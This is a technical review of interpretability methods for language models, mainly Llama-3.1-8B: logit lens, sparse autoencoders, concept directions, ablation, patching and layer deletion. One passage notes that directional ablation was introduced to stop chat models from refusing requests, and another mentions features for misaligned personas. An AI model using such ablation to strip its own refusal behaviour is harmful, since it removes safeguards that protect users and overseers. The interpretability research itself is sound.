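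Gupta and colleagues describe these frequent tokens as the model's early guesses, which later layers refine. But a lens trained to match the final output should also produce frequent tokens when a vector contains little information about the next token. The team tried to rule this out by training lenses with up to 1,000 times fewer updates for the most frequent token, but that token still dominated. This makes a simple training bias less likely, but it doesn't show that the model makes a guess at layer 5, because the model only produces a prediction after the last layer.

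Patterns like these don't always carry over from one model to another. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, a paper at the ACL conference, tested a method called DoLa on ten models. DoLa uses the logit lens to make a model more truthful. It scores each candidate token by how much its probability has grown between an earlier layer $P$ and the final layer:

$$\log \frac{q_{\text{final}}(x)}{q_P(x)}$$

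This should help if factual knowledge builds up gradually, so that true answers gain more than false ones in the later layers. With the original Llama 7B, it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 26% to 32%. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy stayed at 32%, and with Qwen 2 72B it fell from 44% to 39%.

When Da Silva and colleagues plotted the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers by layer, both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so an early layer offers little to contrast with. This can't be the whole explanation, because the plots include Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the two models that gained most on TruthfulQA. Still, a pattern that was useful in the first Llama was useless in Llama 3 8B, which has the same number of layers, so the next model may not behave like either.

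### Sparse autoencoders and Llama Scope

The logit lens can only describe a vector in terms of tokens, while a sparse autoencoder learns its own set of directions from the vectors themselves. This approach is based on the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, each concept has a direction, and the directions overlap but interfere little because only a few concepts apply to any one token.

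He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 sparse autoencoders on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Each one encodes a vector $x$ of 4,096 numbers as a much longer list of mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the 50 largest. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Instead of using TopK, older versions add a penalty to this error, $\lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$, which pushes most of the numbers towards zero. On the residual stream, the older versions did no better with about 150 active features than TopK did with 50.

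A feature is one entry in the long list. Its activation $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly it is present at a token, and its direction $d_i$ is the direction it adds to the rebuilt vector. Training doesn't assign meanings to the features, so researchers work them out afterwards by looking at the texts where each feature is most active.

Llama Scope covers all 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31 as in this report. Each layer has autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the layer. A fourth kind, the transcoder, predicts the MLP's output from its input. Each kind comes in two sizes, with 32,768 and 131,072 features, for a total of about 21 million features across all layers.

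An autoencoder's size affects which concepts a researcher can find. After layer 15, the larger autoencoder has a feature for Brexit, while the closest feature in the smaller one responds to historical movements in general. Someone using the smaller autoencoders to find the layer where the concept of Brexit emerges might conclude that it never does.

To measure what the reconstruction loses, He and colleagues replaced $x$ with $\hat{x}$ and ran the remaining layers. With the larger autoencoder after layer 15, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.162, which makes the typical correct token about 15% less probable. So the 50 or so features omit information that the model uses, which may include concepts that have no feature.

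The autoencoders on the residual stream generally did better than those on sublayer outputs. He and colleagues suspect that several sublayers each write a small part of the same feature, so no single output contains enough of it. If they are right, the model computes many features over several layers.

Comparing reconstruction quality across depth is tricky. An error after layer 5 passes through 26 more layers, which could amplify it or correct it, while an error after layer 31 goes straight to the output. The team's other measure, explained variance, has a different problem:

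$$1 - \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2}$$

This measure compares the error with the length of the vector, not with how much vectors differ from one another. If the vectors at some layer share a large constant part, an autoencoder can score well by reproducing the constant, even though that part doesn't help distinguish one text from another.

### From base features to Instruct

Llama Scope also tests its residual stream autoencoders on Instruct, using about 4,000 real chat histories. It finds no significant drop in quality at any layer except 31. Replacing the stream after layer 15 with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.090 on these chats, compared with 0.162 on the base model. The paper suggests that the increase is smaller because the chats are less sensitive to errors, and doesn't conclude that the features fit Instruct better.

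This fits Du and colleagues' finding that base-model vectors almost always work in Instruct. But a few missing features would barely change an average over ordinary chats. An autoencoder trained on the base model can't have learned a direction that only post-training creates, and Instruct's refusal direction may be one of these. In September 2025 Andy Arditi released a separate set of autoencoders for Instruct, which Neuronpedia hosts under the title "Finding Misaligned Persona Features in Open-Weight Models". Each takes the residual stream as input and has about 131,000 features.

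### Features at different depths

A few of Llama Scope's features fit the common idea that middle layers hold topics and late layers prepare the next token. Llama Scope reports a cluster of related features after layer 15 for wars, pandemics, climate change and financial crises. One feature after layer 24 mostly raises the score of the ending "'t", as in "don't". Neuronpedia lists it as feature 8080, active on about one token in 400. These examples are hand-picked, so they are weak evidence about the other 21 million features.

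Feature 8080 also shows that the labels can be unreliable. GPT-4o mini described it as "negations and contractions emphasizing the absence of something", and nobody has scored that description. The feature promotes tokens such as "'d", "'re" and "'s", which have nothing to do with absence, so a researcher who searched the site for absence might end up studying a feature for contractions instead.

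He and colleagues checked labels more systematically at layers 7, 15 and 23. GPT-4o described 768 randomly chosen features, using the 20 texts that activated each one most, and graded how consistent each pattern was. The team reviewed some of the features by hand and found no clear meaning in about 10%. That rate is low, but the strongest activations are the easiest to explain, and a feature may respond to quite different texts when it activates more weakly.

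Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, compared features across the 36 layers of Pythia-12B. They took the vector at the last token of each of 26,074 exam questions, trained autoencoders at a few layers, and ran each autoencoder on the vectors from all the other layers. Features from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly near the layer they came from. Features from layer 30 stayed active through the upper layers. Features from layers 0 and 2 faded in the middle of the model and partly returned at the end.

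Sawmya and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model suppresses its early word-level features during the main computation and restores them for the prediction. Drift would produce the same result. An autoencoder trained on layer 2 detects features along layer 2's directions, so if the model encodes the same information in other directions at layer 20, the feature stops activating. The team's separate comparison of the vectors themselves supports drift, since it found that the middle layers resemble one another but differ sharply from the layers at both ends. To show that the information was gone at layer 20, they would have needed to train a new probe there and find that it failed.

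Their autoencoders were also very coarse. Each had 512 features, fewer than the model's 5,120 dimensions, and allowed only one to be active at a time, so in effect it sorted the questions into at most 512 groups. A language model named the groups, and the team kept a name if it predicted the feature's activity well enough on ten test questions, with one false alarm allowed. Some of the names they kept are vague. "Natural Phenomena and Processes" counted as a feature for both biology and chemistry, and the closest match for history was "Social Dynamics and Influence".

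## Tracking, moving and removing a concept at a given layer

Probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders show what information a researcher can read from the residual stream at a layer. To test whether the model uses that information, the researcher can subtract the part of each vector that carries the concept, or copy a vector from the model's run on one text into its run on another. Subtraction only works if the researcher knows which part to subtract, which a concept direction is meant to identify.

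### A direction from two averages

To compute a concept direction, a researcher runs two sets of texts through the model, one with the concept and one without it, and records the vector at the last token of each text at some layer. The direction is the difference between the two average vectors, scaled to length 1:

$$D_l = \bar{h}_l^{+} - \bar{h}_l^{-}, \qquad u_l = \frac{D_l}{\|D_l\|}$$

The truth direction that Du and colleagues carried over from the base model to Instruct was of this kind.

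Two preprints by the independent researcher James Henry track such directions. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) measures how far apart the two sets of texts are at each layer, for seven concepts in 35 models. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) follows the directions through 29 base models, using 17 concepts and about 250 pairs of passages per concept. Both include the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and number its layers from 0 to 31. The August 2026 revisions withdraw several claims from the May versions, so summaries of the originals are out of date.

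A direction captures whatever separates the two sets of texts, which may not be the concept it is named after. 31 people checked a sample of the passages and found that the texts meant to lack moral valence were mostly morally bad, not neutral. The resulting direction therefore separates morally good texts from morally bad ones, rather than texts that make a moral judgement from texts that don't.

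The difference between two averages can also miss a concept that a probe finds. On six of the models, Henry compared these directions with trained probes on the same unseen texts, scoring each by the chance that it ranks a text with the concept above a text without it. Probes averaged 99.8% and directions 96.5%. In about half of the 102 combinations of model and concept, the two were practically equal. Most of the shortfall came from a few concepts, such as causation and authorisation, for which the probes did very well, so the information was present but not along the line between the averages.

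### How the direction turns with depth

Each layer adds to the stream, so the difference between the averages changes by addition too:

$$D_{l+1} = D_l + \Delta a_l + \Delta m_l$$

Here $\Delta a_l$ is the difference between the average attention outputs for the two sets of texts, and $\Delta m_l$ is the same difference for the MLP outputs. The direction stays the same if the layer adds the same average output to both sets or adds more of the existing difference. It turns when the layer adds a difference that points elsewhere.

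Henry measured the turning with the cosine between the directions at the start and end of each stretch of layers in which the two sets of texts move apart and, usually, draw closer again. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The average over all 29 models was 0.285. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.205, the third lowest, which corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so the start and end directions still have a little in common.

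The old direction can still be present when its cosine with the new one is low. Suppose the early difference stays in the residual stream unchanged, and later layers add a difference at right angles to it that is 4.8 times as long. The cosine between the early difference and the combined difference is then about 0.2.

Some of the apparent turning is also noise. Henry split the texts in half and computed each direction separately from each half. In seven models, the two versions had a cosine of about 0.97. The seven included Llama-3.2-3B but not Llama-3.1-8B. That cosine is far above 0.285, but Henry measured it at the layers where the texts are furthest apart. Directions at the start of a stretch are noisier, so the fair baseline is probably lower than 0.97. Longer stretches also tend to have lower cosines, so the 0.285 figure depends partly on how the method divides the model into stretches.

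A concept's direction turns enough between layers 10 and 25 to mislead a researcher who looks for the layer-10 direction at layer 25. Finding little of it there doesn't show that the concept has faded, and the same applies to weak results from the autoencoders that Sawmya and colleagues ran on other layers.

### Separation, coherence and velocity

*The Concept Allocation Zone* describes each layer with three numbers. Separation is the distance between the two averages, divided by how spread out the texts are:

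$$S(l) = \frac{\|\bar{h}_l^{+} - \bar{h}_l^{-}\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_l^{+} + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_l^{-}\right)}}$$

The term $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the variance of one set of texts summed over all 4,096 dimensions, so the denominator is roughly the distance of a typical text from the average of its own set. If the averages are 6 apart and texts typically lie 5 from their own average, the separation is 1.2. The highest separation for any of the seven concepts in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, was similar, at 1.17.

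Henry points out that two layers with equal separation can differ in how well a classifier could tell the sets apart. This is because the denominator of separation counts variation in every dimension, including those unrelated to the concept. If the texts become twice as spread out in irrelevant dimensions, separation falls by nearly half, but a probe that ignores those dimensions does as well as before.

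Coherence pools the vectors from both sets of texts and asks how much of their total variance lies along a single direction:

$$C(l) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components, largest first. High coherence means that one direction dominates, but that direction could reflect topic or length rather than the concept, so the measure is hard to interpret on its own. For causation in OPT-2.7B, a 32-layer model, coherence was highest about a quarter of the way through the layers and was already falling when separation reached its last peak at layer 23.

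Velocity is the change in separation from one layer to the next, after averaging each layer with its two neighbours. Written out, the average leaves only two terms:

$$v(l) = \frac{S(l+1) - S(l-2)}{3}$$

If separation jumps at layer 10 and is flat before and after, velocity is equally high at layers 9, 10 and 11. The single jump therefore covers three layers on a plot of velocity, and a reader could mistake it for a gradual rise.

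The method defines a concept's zones using only the separation curve, $S(l)$. It finds the curve's peaks and cuts the model at the lowest point between each pair of neighbouring peaks. Each piece is a Concept Allocation Zone. The zones cover every layer, because the first always starts at layer 0 and the last always ends at the final layer, so knowing that a layer is in a zone gives no information about that layer. In GPT-2 XL, the zone for causation is the entire model.

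The peaks are more informative, and a concept often has more than one. In the larger set of 17 concepts, 380 of the 493 model-concept pairs had at least two zones. In the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, for example, separation for the order of events peaks at layer 4 and again at layer 12. The number of peaks depends on the settings. When Henry lowered the minimum height of a peak from 10% of the curve's maximum to 0.5%, the count for seven concepts in GPT-2 XL rose from 7 to 10.

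Two peaks could mean that the model represents the concept twice, first perhaps from individual words and later from the meaning of the whole passage. The directions at the shallow and deep peaks are quite different, with average cosines between 0.12 and 0.41 for the six concepts that had such pairs. But a single direction that turns gradually would also produce this difference, and Henry doesn't claim to have settled which explanation is right. A test didn't support the idea that shallow peaks reflect individual words, since the directions at both peaks were almost at right angles to the input vectors of words related to the concept.

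Before running the analysis, Henry published seven predictions, and the revised preprint confirms none of them. One was that concepts appear in a consistent order across models. For the seven concepts, the median rank correlation between a model's order and the average order was 0.05, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That calculation placed each concept at the zone with the highest overall score, which combines height, width and coherence. Placing each concept at its tallest peak instead raised the correlation to 0.43. Whether the models seem to share an order therefore depends on which peak is used to locate each concept.

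The layer where a concept peaks also depends on the texts used. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the passages for the seven concepts. Henry repeated the analysis on four models with passages from 14 language models, and the peaks moved by a median of 9.4% of the model's depth, which would be three layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Subtracting the direction

Directional ablation removes from a vector $h$ whatever it has along a direction $u$ of length 1:

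$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

The dot product $h \cdot u$ measures how far $h$ extends along $u$. The formula subtracts that much of $u$ from $h$ and leaves the part at right angles to $u$ unchanged. For example, with two dimensions instead of 4,096, if $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (10, 5)$, the dot product is 10, so the formula subtracts $(6, 8)$ and leaves $(4, -3)$, whose dot product with $u$ is zero.

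Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 to stop chat models from refusing requests. They applied it at every layer and looked at what the models wrote. Henry applies it at a few chosen layers and measures how much separation remains at the final layer.

Separation has to be measured at a later layer than the subtraction. If $u$ is the concept direction at the layer where it is subtracted, the whole difference between the two averages lies along $u$, so ablation makes the averages equal. Separation at that layer therefore falls to zero for any concept, whether or not the model uses it. Later layers can rebuild the difference from what is left, such as information in other directions or at other tokens, and only the amount they fail to rebuild is evidence about the model.

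Ablating the concept's direction reduced the final separation by 66% on average, while ablating a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. The random direction is a weak baseline because, in 4,096 dimensions, it has almost no overlap with the difference between the texts, so any direction that carries some of that difference will beat it. The average excludes the 21 of 493 combinations in which ablation didn't reduce separation. Most of these came from two small GPT-2 models, where ablation often increased separation.

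Henry then asked whether ablation works better at some layers than at others. One candidate was the layer just past the end of each zone, where the direction seemed to have stopped turning. Ablation worked better there than at the separation peak in 341 of 493 combinations (69%), including all 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. But these layers are also deeper than the peaks, and ablating them worked better than ablating other layers of similar depth in only 263 combinations (53%), which is no better than chance. Depth explains most of the advantage, and Henry withdrew an earlier claim that the end of the turning matters in itself.

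Llama-3.1-8B is an exception here, because the chosen layers outperformed the controls for all 17 concepts even at similar depth, by 11 percentage points on average. Only two other models showed an advantage for every concept. The result could be real, but the comparison wasn't quite even. A concept's last zone ends at layer 31, and the model has no deeper layer to use as a control, so the control came from inside the zone and was slightly shallower. Results for single models can also be unstable. In the simpler comparison with the peaks, one small model's success rate dropped from 59% to 29% when Henry reran the analysis.

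### Why the deepest site wins

When a concept has several zones, a researcher can ablate it at one site per zone. Henry tried each site alone and every combination of sites in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B. In 40 of the 42 cases with more than one site, the deepest site was the most effective single site for ablation.

This doesn't show that concepts are located in deep layers. Henry warns that a measurement at the final layer favours deep sites, because fewer layers remain to rebuild what the ablation removed. Suppose every later layer restored 4% of the original separation. After ablation at layer 11, the remaining 20 layers would restore 80%, but after ablation at layer 28, the remaining three would restore only 12%. The deeper site would look far more effective, although by assumption the layers don't differ. In Henry's method the deepest site is always the last layer or close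 to it, so this bias alone would produce a result near 42 out of 42.

Even at the best site, ablation never came close to removing all the separation. Ablating at all sites together removed more of it than ablating at the best single site in 13 of 16 cases in Qwen2.5-7B, but in none of the 26 cases in the other two models. Adding sites may fail to help because the first ablation changes the vectors deeper in the model, so directions computed beforehand no longer fit them. Llama-3.1-8B wasn't part of this test, and three models are too few to predict which pattern it would follow.

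### Copying a vector between two texts

Activation patching doesn't need a concept direction, because it moves the whole vector. *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, a 2026 paper in the Findings of the ACL conference, uses it to compare narrow concepts with broad ones. In one of its examples, Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026) run the model three times:

1. In the source run, the model reads "A round bread with a hole is called bagel", and the researchers save the vector at "bagel" after every layer.
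2. In the original run, the model reads "The color of a cherry is", and they record its score for "brown" as the next token.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the cherry sentence again, but after layer $l$ the researchers replace the vector at "cherry" with the saved vector for "bagel". They record the score for "brown" again.

The effect at layer $l$ is the patched score minus the original score:

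$$\Delta(l) = z_{\text{brown}}(\text{patched at } l) - z_{\text{brown}}(\text{original})$$

If the score for "brown" is 4 in the original run and 9 in the patched run, the effect is 5. Repeating the patched run for every layer gives a curve of effects. When a noun has several tokens, the team averages their vectors and replaces the vector of every token in the other noun with that average.

Unlike separation, this effect is a change in the model's prediction. A large effect at layer $l$ means that the vector there contains enough information to change the answer and that later layers still use it. It doesn't mean that layer $l$ computed that information. Patching at $h_0$, before any layer has run, would have the same effect as typing "bagel" in place of "cherry". For a single-token noun, that should change the answer as effectively as any later patch could.

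Replacing the noun's vector also stops having an effect at some depth, even if the concept hasn't faded, because attention has already carried the relevant information to the last token, where the model produces its answer. This fits Csordás and colleagues' arithmetic experiment on Llama 3.1 8B.

Almeida and colleagues describe a concept as stored in the layers where patching has the largest effects, but patching cannot support a claim that strong. The curve shows the layers at which the noun's vector can still change the answer. Its shape depends as much on when the model reads the noun as on when it forms the concept.

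### The centre of gravity

To compare concepts, Almeida and colleagues reduce each curve to a single number. They take the five layers with the largest effects, give each one a weight that grows exponentially with its effect, and average the layer numbers:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\Delta(l_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{\Delta(l_j)}}, \qquad \text{centre} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, l_i$$

The centre is a weighted average, so it can fall on a layer where patching has no effect. Suppose patching has an effect of 10 at layers 8 and 24 and no effect at any other layer. Those two layers each get a weight of almost exactly one half, so the centre is about $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 24 = 16$, which would lead a researcher to study the wrong layer.

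The exponential makes the centre sensitive to small differences between peaks. If the effect at layer 24 is 7 instead of 10, its weight falls to about 5% and the centre moves from 16 to 8.8. The centre can therefore lie midway between two peaks or close to the higher one, and the full curve is needed to tell which.

The same problem arises when the team averages over nouns to get a concept's centre. If half the nouns have their centre at layer 8 and half at layer 24, the concept's centre is at layer 16, even though no noun has its centre there. A centre of gravity is safest for comparing curves with similar shapes and a single peak.

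### Narrow concepts before broad ones

The team took nouns for animals, food and trees from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, and had xAI's Grok-3 arrange them in hierarchies. In the food hierarchy, for instance, soda and tea come under beverage. The data contain 892 source prompts and 241 concepts. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the narrower concept had an earlier centre than the broader one directly above it.

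| Model | Animals | Food | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62 | 71 | 22 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 53 | 67 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67 | 73 | 89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58 | 78 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 50 | 63 | 69 |

Almeida and colleagues summarise this as 61% to 78%, and call it a moderate indication that narrower concepts come first. That range covers 12 of the 18 results. The others run from 22%, where broader concepts usually came first, to 89%. Chance would give 50%, and the plain average of the table is 66%, so the tendency is weak. Llama-3.1-8B isn't among the six models, and the two Llama models that are included have completely different results for trees.

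The tendency is less certain than the statistical tests make it look. By one test, 16 of the 18 results are significant at the 5% level, and by another, 14 are. But each broader concept is compared with about seven narrower concepts directly below it, so if its centre happens to be late, it will tend to produce several successes at once. The tree results vary most, perhaps because their 45 comparisons involve only six broader concepts. The order is also related to how common the words are, with a significant link in six of the twelve combinations the team could test.

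When the team patched single attention heads instead of whole layers, only the two Llama models showed narrower concepts coming first with any consistency. The team suspects that each concept is spread over many heads, so that replacing what one head reads from the noun has little effect while the others still read "cherry".

Patching can also separate a concept from the language that expresses it. Dumas and colleagues (2025), whose earlier work Almeida and colleagues cite, patched vectors between translation tasks. They concluded that models represent concepts independently of language and process the language in earlier layers. The two studies use different tokens and tasks, so their layers aren't directly comparable. But the translation result makes it less likely that a patched vector carries only the identity of a particular word.

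### Readable but not used

Ablation and patching can give opposite impressions of the same model. In Gemma-2-2B, a classifier separated texts with a concept from texts without it with a score of 0.948, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ablating the concept direction left the score at 0.95. In GPT-2, the same procedure lowered it from 0.995 to 0.64. Henry explains that Gemma-2 spreads each concept over many more directions, so 250 pairs of texts are too few to estimate the right one, and subtracting the estimate removes almost nothing. Patching, which needs no estimate, recovered the concept almost completely in Gemma-2.

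A failed ablation is poor evidence that a model doesn't use a concept. This problem probably affects Llama-3.1-8B less than Gemma-2, because in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the directions estimated from each half of the texts were nearly the same.

Even a successful ablation, one that reduces separation at the final layer, may not change the model's behaviour, because the two averages could move closer together without changing any prediction. Henry has designed a large behavioural test but hasn't run it. A pilot on 28 base models, which didn't include Llama-3.1-8B, examined next-token predictions. In 27 of the models, ablating the concept's own direction had an effect that ablating other directions didn't. But ablating at the layer with the highest separation had no more effect than ablating at a matched control layer.

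With their truth directions, Du and colleagues similarly found that the statements easiest to classify were among the hardest to flip. Henry's pilot is more direct evidence against using a readability curve to choose where to intervene, because it compared layers, while Du and colleagues compared sets of statements.

Henry also mentions a small experiment on steering, which means adding a concept direction to the stream to change what the model writes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single fixed direction for sentiment worked in the shallow and middle zones but had almost no effect in the deep zone. Giving each layer in the deep zone its own direction produced the experiment's strongest effect, as one would expect if the direction turns from layer to layer. The experiment covered one concept in one model, and nobody has independently confirmed that the text still made sense at the strongest setting.

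## Deleting a single layer

Deleting a layer removes everything it would have added to the residual stream, at every token and for every concept. This is much cruder than subtracting a concept direction, which changes the residual stream along one line, but deletion requires no labelled texts or estimated direction. A researcher can skip each of the 32 layers in turn, rerun a standard test and see which deletions lower the score.

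### What skipping a layer removes

Write $r_l = a_l + m_l$ for what layer $l$ adds to the stream. Normally $h_{l+1} = h_l + r_l$, and after deletion

$$h_{l+1} = h_l$$

Setting all of a layer's weights to zero has exactly the same effect as deleting it. Attention ends by multiplying by an output matrix, and the MLP ends by multiplying by $W_{\text{down}}$. Llama's layers have no constant terms, so if those two matrices contain only zeros, both sublayers output zero vectors and the residual stream passes through unchanged. In a network without a residual stream, a layer of zeros would output only zeros.

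If $r'_k$ is what a later layer $k$ adds once layer $l$ is gone, the final state is

$$h'_{32} = h_{32} - r_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{31} (r'_k - r_k)$$

The sum is empty for layer 31, so the only damage is the missing $r_{31}$. The sum for layer 0 has 31 terms, which can add to the damage or offset part of it.

The later sublayers normalise their input, so the deletion's effect on them depends mostly on how far $r_l$ would have turned the stream. An addition at right angles to the stream turns it by about 6 degrees if it is a tenth of the stream's length, and by 45 degrees if it is the same length.

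Some researchers use "ablation" for a far more destructive operation. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports zeroing "activations at a given layer" in Llama-3.2-3B. By its measure of the change in output probabilities, the damage was 100% in the early and middle layers and 95% in the late ones. Skipping a layer normally does far less damage, which suggests that the zeroed activations were the residual stream itself. If so, the experiment erased the embedding and everything the earlier layers had added.

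### Averages and half-layers

A gentler alternative is mean ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its average over many texts:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \bar{r}_l$$

Deleting a layer removes both the part of its output that depends on the text and the part that is the same for every text. The later layers were trained on a residual stream that always includes the constant part, so losing it can disrupt them even though it carries no information about the text. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes only the part that depends on the text.

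How much this matters depends on the component. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using the five attention heads that matter most for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Zeroing the heads' outputs lowered the GSM8K score by 41% and replacing them with their averages lowered it by 36%, a difference within the noise, so the constant part hardly matters for those heads. It may matter a great deal in an early layer, for reasons given below.

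A researcher can also delete half a layer. Without attention, the layer becomes

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

and without the MLP it becomes $h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l$. Deleting attention changes the MLP's output too, because the MLP no longer receives what attention would have added.

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (June 2026), Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues removed up to 16 attention sublayers from five models, including Llama-3-8B, starting with those whose output was most similar to their input. They measured accuracy and whether explanations of the model's answers stayed faithful. The tool LIME ranked the words of each question by their importance to the answer. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when the top-ranked words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words remain, so lower is better.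 The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on ARC Easy (school science questions) and BoolQ (yes/no questions).

| Attention sublayers removed | ARC Easy accuracy (%) | BoolQ accuracy (%) | BoolQ comprehensiveness | BoolQ sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5 | 82.1 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 81.4 | 82.0 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 81.6 | 82.2 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 16 | 56.4 | 80.7 | 0.373 | 0.110 |

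Read at face value, removing one attention sublayer left the answers alone but made the explanations nearly worthless. I'd be wary of that row.

The team removed the sublayers cumulatively, so the model missing four sublayers also lacks the first one removed, yet its scores are almost back to normal. The abnormal scores after the first removal therefore seem more likely to be an artefact of one run than a sign that removing that sublayer matters only when the other three are present.

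The team's result on calibration is easier to believe. They sorted answers into ten bins by the model's confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. For Llama-3-8B, the gap on ARC Easy and on a set of tweets grew as they deleted more attention sublayers. A deletion can change a model's probabilities without changing its top answer, in which case accuracy stays the same.

Removing MLPs does more harm than removing attention sublayers. Tropeano and colleagues left MLPs out of their experiments because of earlier results. Removing eight MLPs from a Llama model had cut average accuracy from 68.2% to 61.9%, while removing eight attention sublayers left it at 68.1%. In Mistral, accuracy was 53.4% with eight MLPs removed and 69.7% with eight attention sublayers removed. The MLP also holds most of a layer's parameters, so most of the damage from deleting a whole layer of Llama-3.1-8B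 probably comes from losing the MLP.

### Most layers are dispensable one at a time

In 2016, researchers found that image-recognition networks with residual connections still work when a layer is missing. Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on a transformer in 2023. Only the very first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer caused a barely perceptible rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average prediction loss. (A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.)

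Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a larger version on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They deleted each layer in turn and, in a separate experiment, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, so that layer 11, say, ran before layer 10. On a million tokens of text, the altered models' top predictions matched the originals' 72% to 95% of the time without any retraining.

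That range can't include the first layer, since deleting it was catastrophic in every model. Without it, the models spread their probability thinly over many tokens rather than getting stuck on one. Interventions on the last layer also did more harm than those in the middle, although swapping GPT-2's last two layers did fairly little harm. In the middle, swapping two adjacent layers did less harm than deleting one, so their order doesn't matter much, but each still contributes something.

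Lad and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) and Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers), but not Llama-3.1-8B. The 72% to 95% range doesn't cover any of these Llama models, though they report a similar pattern on benchmark questions across all the models they tested.

### The four-stage hypothesis

From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that a language model works in four stages. They say the boundaries are approximate and that stages can overlap within a layer.

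They call the opening stage detokenization. The tokenizer splits many words into pieces, so the model has to join pieces such as "refurb" and its endings before it can treat them as one word. In early layers, attention heads mostly look at the few tokens just before the current one, and this preference weakens with depth. They also found a head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that carries information from a word's earlier pieces to its last piece, and that behaves differently on random tokens that don't form a word.

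The next stage is feature engineering, in which the model builds up meanings from context. The team trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. In the Llama 3.2 models, as in the others, accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. The logit lens still showed very uncertain predictions at this stage, which the team takes to mean that the model isn't yet using the features to predict. This evidence is weak because the lens works poorly on earlier layers.

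In the third stage, prediction ensembling, the model turns features into candidates for the next token. To find the neurons involved, the team multiplied each MLP neuron's output weights by the output matrix $W_U$, which gives the neuron's effect on every token's score:

$$W_U\, w_{\text{out}}$$

A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and barely affects the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the models and are densest about 85% of the way through, which would be around layer 27 in Llama-3.1-8B. The logit lens's predictions approach the models' final predictions fastest over the same layers.

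To test whether prediction neurons work together, the team used the activations of 32 of them in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". A probe on several neurons did better than a probe on any one, and sometimes better than the model itself. The comparison with the model favors the probe, because the probe only had to learn this one task, while the model has to choose among about 50,000 tokens.

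In the last stage, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and the model's prediction narrows. The original paper calls this residual sharpening, and the 2025 NeurIPS version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls it residual calibration. Running a block of five late layers twice made the models' predictions more certain, while repeating earlier blocks had less effect. MLP outputs are also largest in the final layers of all 16 models, but this is weaker evidence, because the residual stream vector is longer in late layers and outputs there must be larger to have the same effect.

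Word senses are easiest to read in the middle of the model, which is also where deleting a layer does the least harm. If a single middle layer worked out the sense of "bank", deleting it should make the model's predictions worse. Lad and colleagues suggest that the model combines several overlapping paths to the same prediction, so it can lose one and still make that prediction. If so, deleting a single layer can't show where the model works out the sense, because the other paths make up for the missing one.

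### Llama-3.1-8B, test by test

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects of deleting a layer from Llama-3.1-8B. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, deleting an early layer lowered accuracy by up to 0.3 (30 percentage points). On a second measure, based on cross-entropy, the drop reached 0.5. Deleting a middle or late layer barely changed the score, and a few deletions slightly improved it.

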